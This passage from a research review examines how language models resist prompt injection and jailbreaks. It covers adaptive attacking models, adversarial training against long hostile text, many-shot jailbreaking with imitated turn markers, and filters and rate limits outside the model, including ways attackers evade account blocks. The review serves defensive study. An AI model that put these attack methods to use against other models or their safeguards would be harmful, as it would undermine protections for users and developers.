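The result also depends on the attacker. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacking model, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 attempts. Its resistance fell to 87% only when the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon. A robustness score can therefore go out of date as better attacking models become available, even if the defended model doesn't change.

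These figures probably overstate the danger to users of the finished products. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the Gemini defenses that operate outside the model. They also gave the attacker harmless goals, such as logging a health reading, so that a model couldn't resist just by recognizing something dangerous. That makes the test a good measure of whether a model keeps to the user's instructions, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often real attacks cause harm. The evaluation didn't include models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

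### More hostile text than in training

An attacker can also use more hostile text than the training data contained. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied how much hostile text training must include to protect a model against jailbreaks that use more of it at test time. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to do something it would normally refuse.

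Their theory covers a simplified transformer that predicts a number from examples in its prompt. The prompt has N clean examples, followed by M examples that an attacker has altered within a fixed limit. For examples with d dimensions, the error after training with M_train altered examples and testing with M_test is at most of the order

d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

Doubling M_test multiplies the bound's last term by 4, while doubling M_train divides it by 16. So if the attacker alters four times as many examples, doubling the number altered in training keeps the bound the same. This is a weaker requirement than in Li and colleagues' theorem about Mamba, which requires fewer outliers at test than in the average training prompt. However, the bound is so loose that even its smallest value exceeds the error of a model that always predicts zero. It suggests how the number of altered training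 examples must grow with the attack, but not that the trained model is accurate.

Fu and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on requests followed by 5 to 50 tokens of hostile text, then tested them with up to 120 tokens. Training with 20 tokens reduced attack success by at least 30% at every length tested. Resistance therefore extended to six times the training length, although the length of one hostile passage is only a rough stand-in for the number of bad passages.

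The protection from training extended less reliably to other kinds of attack. For the attack used in training, the success rate followed the predicted pattern in all five models. One attack of a different type succeeded against Vicuna-7B 84% of the time before training, 42% after training with 20 tokens, and 55% after training with 50, so training on longer text didn't help further. The success rate of another type of attack dropped to zero.

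### Lowering the curve or flattening it

Many-shot jailbreaking uses a prompt with many examples of an assistant behaving badly, which the model may imitate. Every example is hostile, so the contamination ratio r is 100% whether there are eight examples or forty-eight. Because only the count changes, the attack is a clean test of whether resistance extends to numbers of examples outside the training range.

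Researchers track the attack through the negative log-likelihood of a bad response, which falls as the response becomes more probable. With n examples in the prompt, it roughly follows a power law:

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α)

A defense can raise C, which makes the bad response less likely at every n, or reduce α, so that extra examples have less effect, or none if α reaches zero. If α is 0.1 and training raises C by 20%, an attacker needs about 6.2 times as many examples (1.2¹⁰) to get back to the same NLL. An attack that took 50 examples now takes about 310, which is an obstacle in a short prompt but not in a long one.

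Earlier work had found that fine-tuning raised C but left α unchanged. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), however, fine-tuning flattened the curve. The experiment tested two defenses on Llama-3.1-8B, input cleaning and fine-tuning. Input cleaning removes the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so an attacker can only imitate them. Fine-tuning used about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and hostile prompts with appropriate final answers. Half the hostile prompts had real markers and half had imitations.

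The table shows the share of appropriate responses at the largest number of hostile examples, averaged over two language-model judges.

| Hostile examples | Untuned | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, in training | 3.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Harmful answers, in training | 55.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Harmful answers, second source | 71.0 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 |
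| Harmful answers, third source | 78.5 | 100 | 96.0 | 99.5 |

Cleaning made insulting responses less likely but left the slope of the curve unchanged at −0.013 per doubling of the examples. Fine-tuning brought that slope to about zero. On the harmful answers used in training, fine-tuning reduced the slope but didn't eliminate it. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start working again at around 256 examples, which is more than the model's context can hold.

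The tuned model doesn't seem to be ignoring all examples, which would also flatten the curve but make the model less useful. It learned a harmless task from examples as well as it did before tuning, and it refused fewer harmless requests.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter curve to the imitation markers in their training data, but the range of counts may matter just as much. In the earlier work, training prompts had up to ten hostile examples and test prompts had up to thirty. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on up to 48, so their flat curve is evidence about counts inside the training range, whereas the earlier failure came from testing beyond it. Training on up to ten examples with imitation markers, then testing on several hundred in a model with a longer context, would show which explanation is right. Ackerman and Panickssery also suspect that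 cleaning worked so well partly because such a small model couldn't interpret the imitations.

### Attack costs and safeguards outside the model

Even if training can't stop every attacker, it can make attacks take more effort. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, successful attacks took a median of 19 rounds against RETA and 11 against Meta-SecAlign. These medians exclude failed attacks, and a round means different things for different attacks, so they measure effort only roughly. In the Google DeepMind evaluation, 21 of the 34 successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon needed more than 150 attempts. A service that blocked an account after 150 suspicious attempts would have stopped those 21, unless the attacker used several accounts or practiced on another copy of the model.

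Training can also work alongside safeguards outside the model. If 3% of attacks get past the model and an independent check misses 10% of those, 0.3% get through. But an adaptive attacker can look for text that defeats both, so the combined rate could be close to 3%. The most useful outside safeguards are ones that planted text can't influence, such as a rule that an email tool may write only to addresses the user has supplied. Some agent designs go further and fix the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. He and colleagues didn't compare RETA with these designs, because existing tests don't allow a fair comparison.

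*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards for secrets in a developer's instructions. Every defense that relied on the model failed within 300 rounds of adaptive attack. A filter in the application's own code, which blocked any response containing text from those instructions, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Without the filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks on the layered defenses leaked anything, and none revealed a secret.

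The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches, so both could have missed a secret disclosed in altered form. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells testing for such defenses. The point about fixed rules is still reasonable, but it applies best when the developer can specify in advance what must not happen. A filter can block a known password or an unapproved payment, but it can't recognize a wrong album title without knowing the right one. For false passages, the closest equivalent is certified aggregation, which doesn't need to recognize the planted text.
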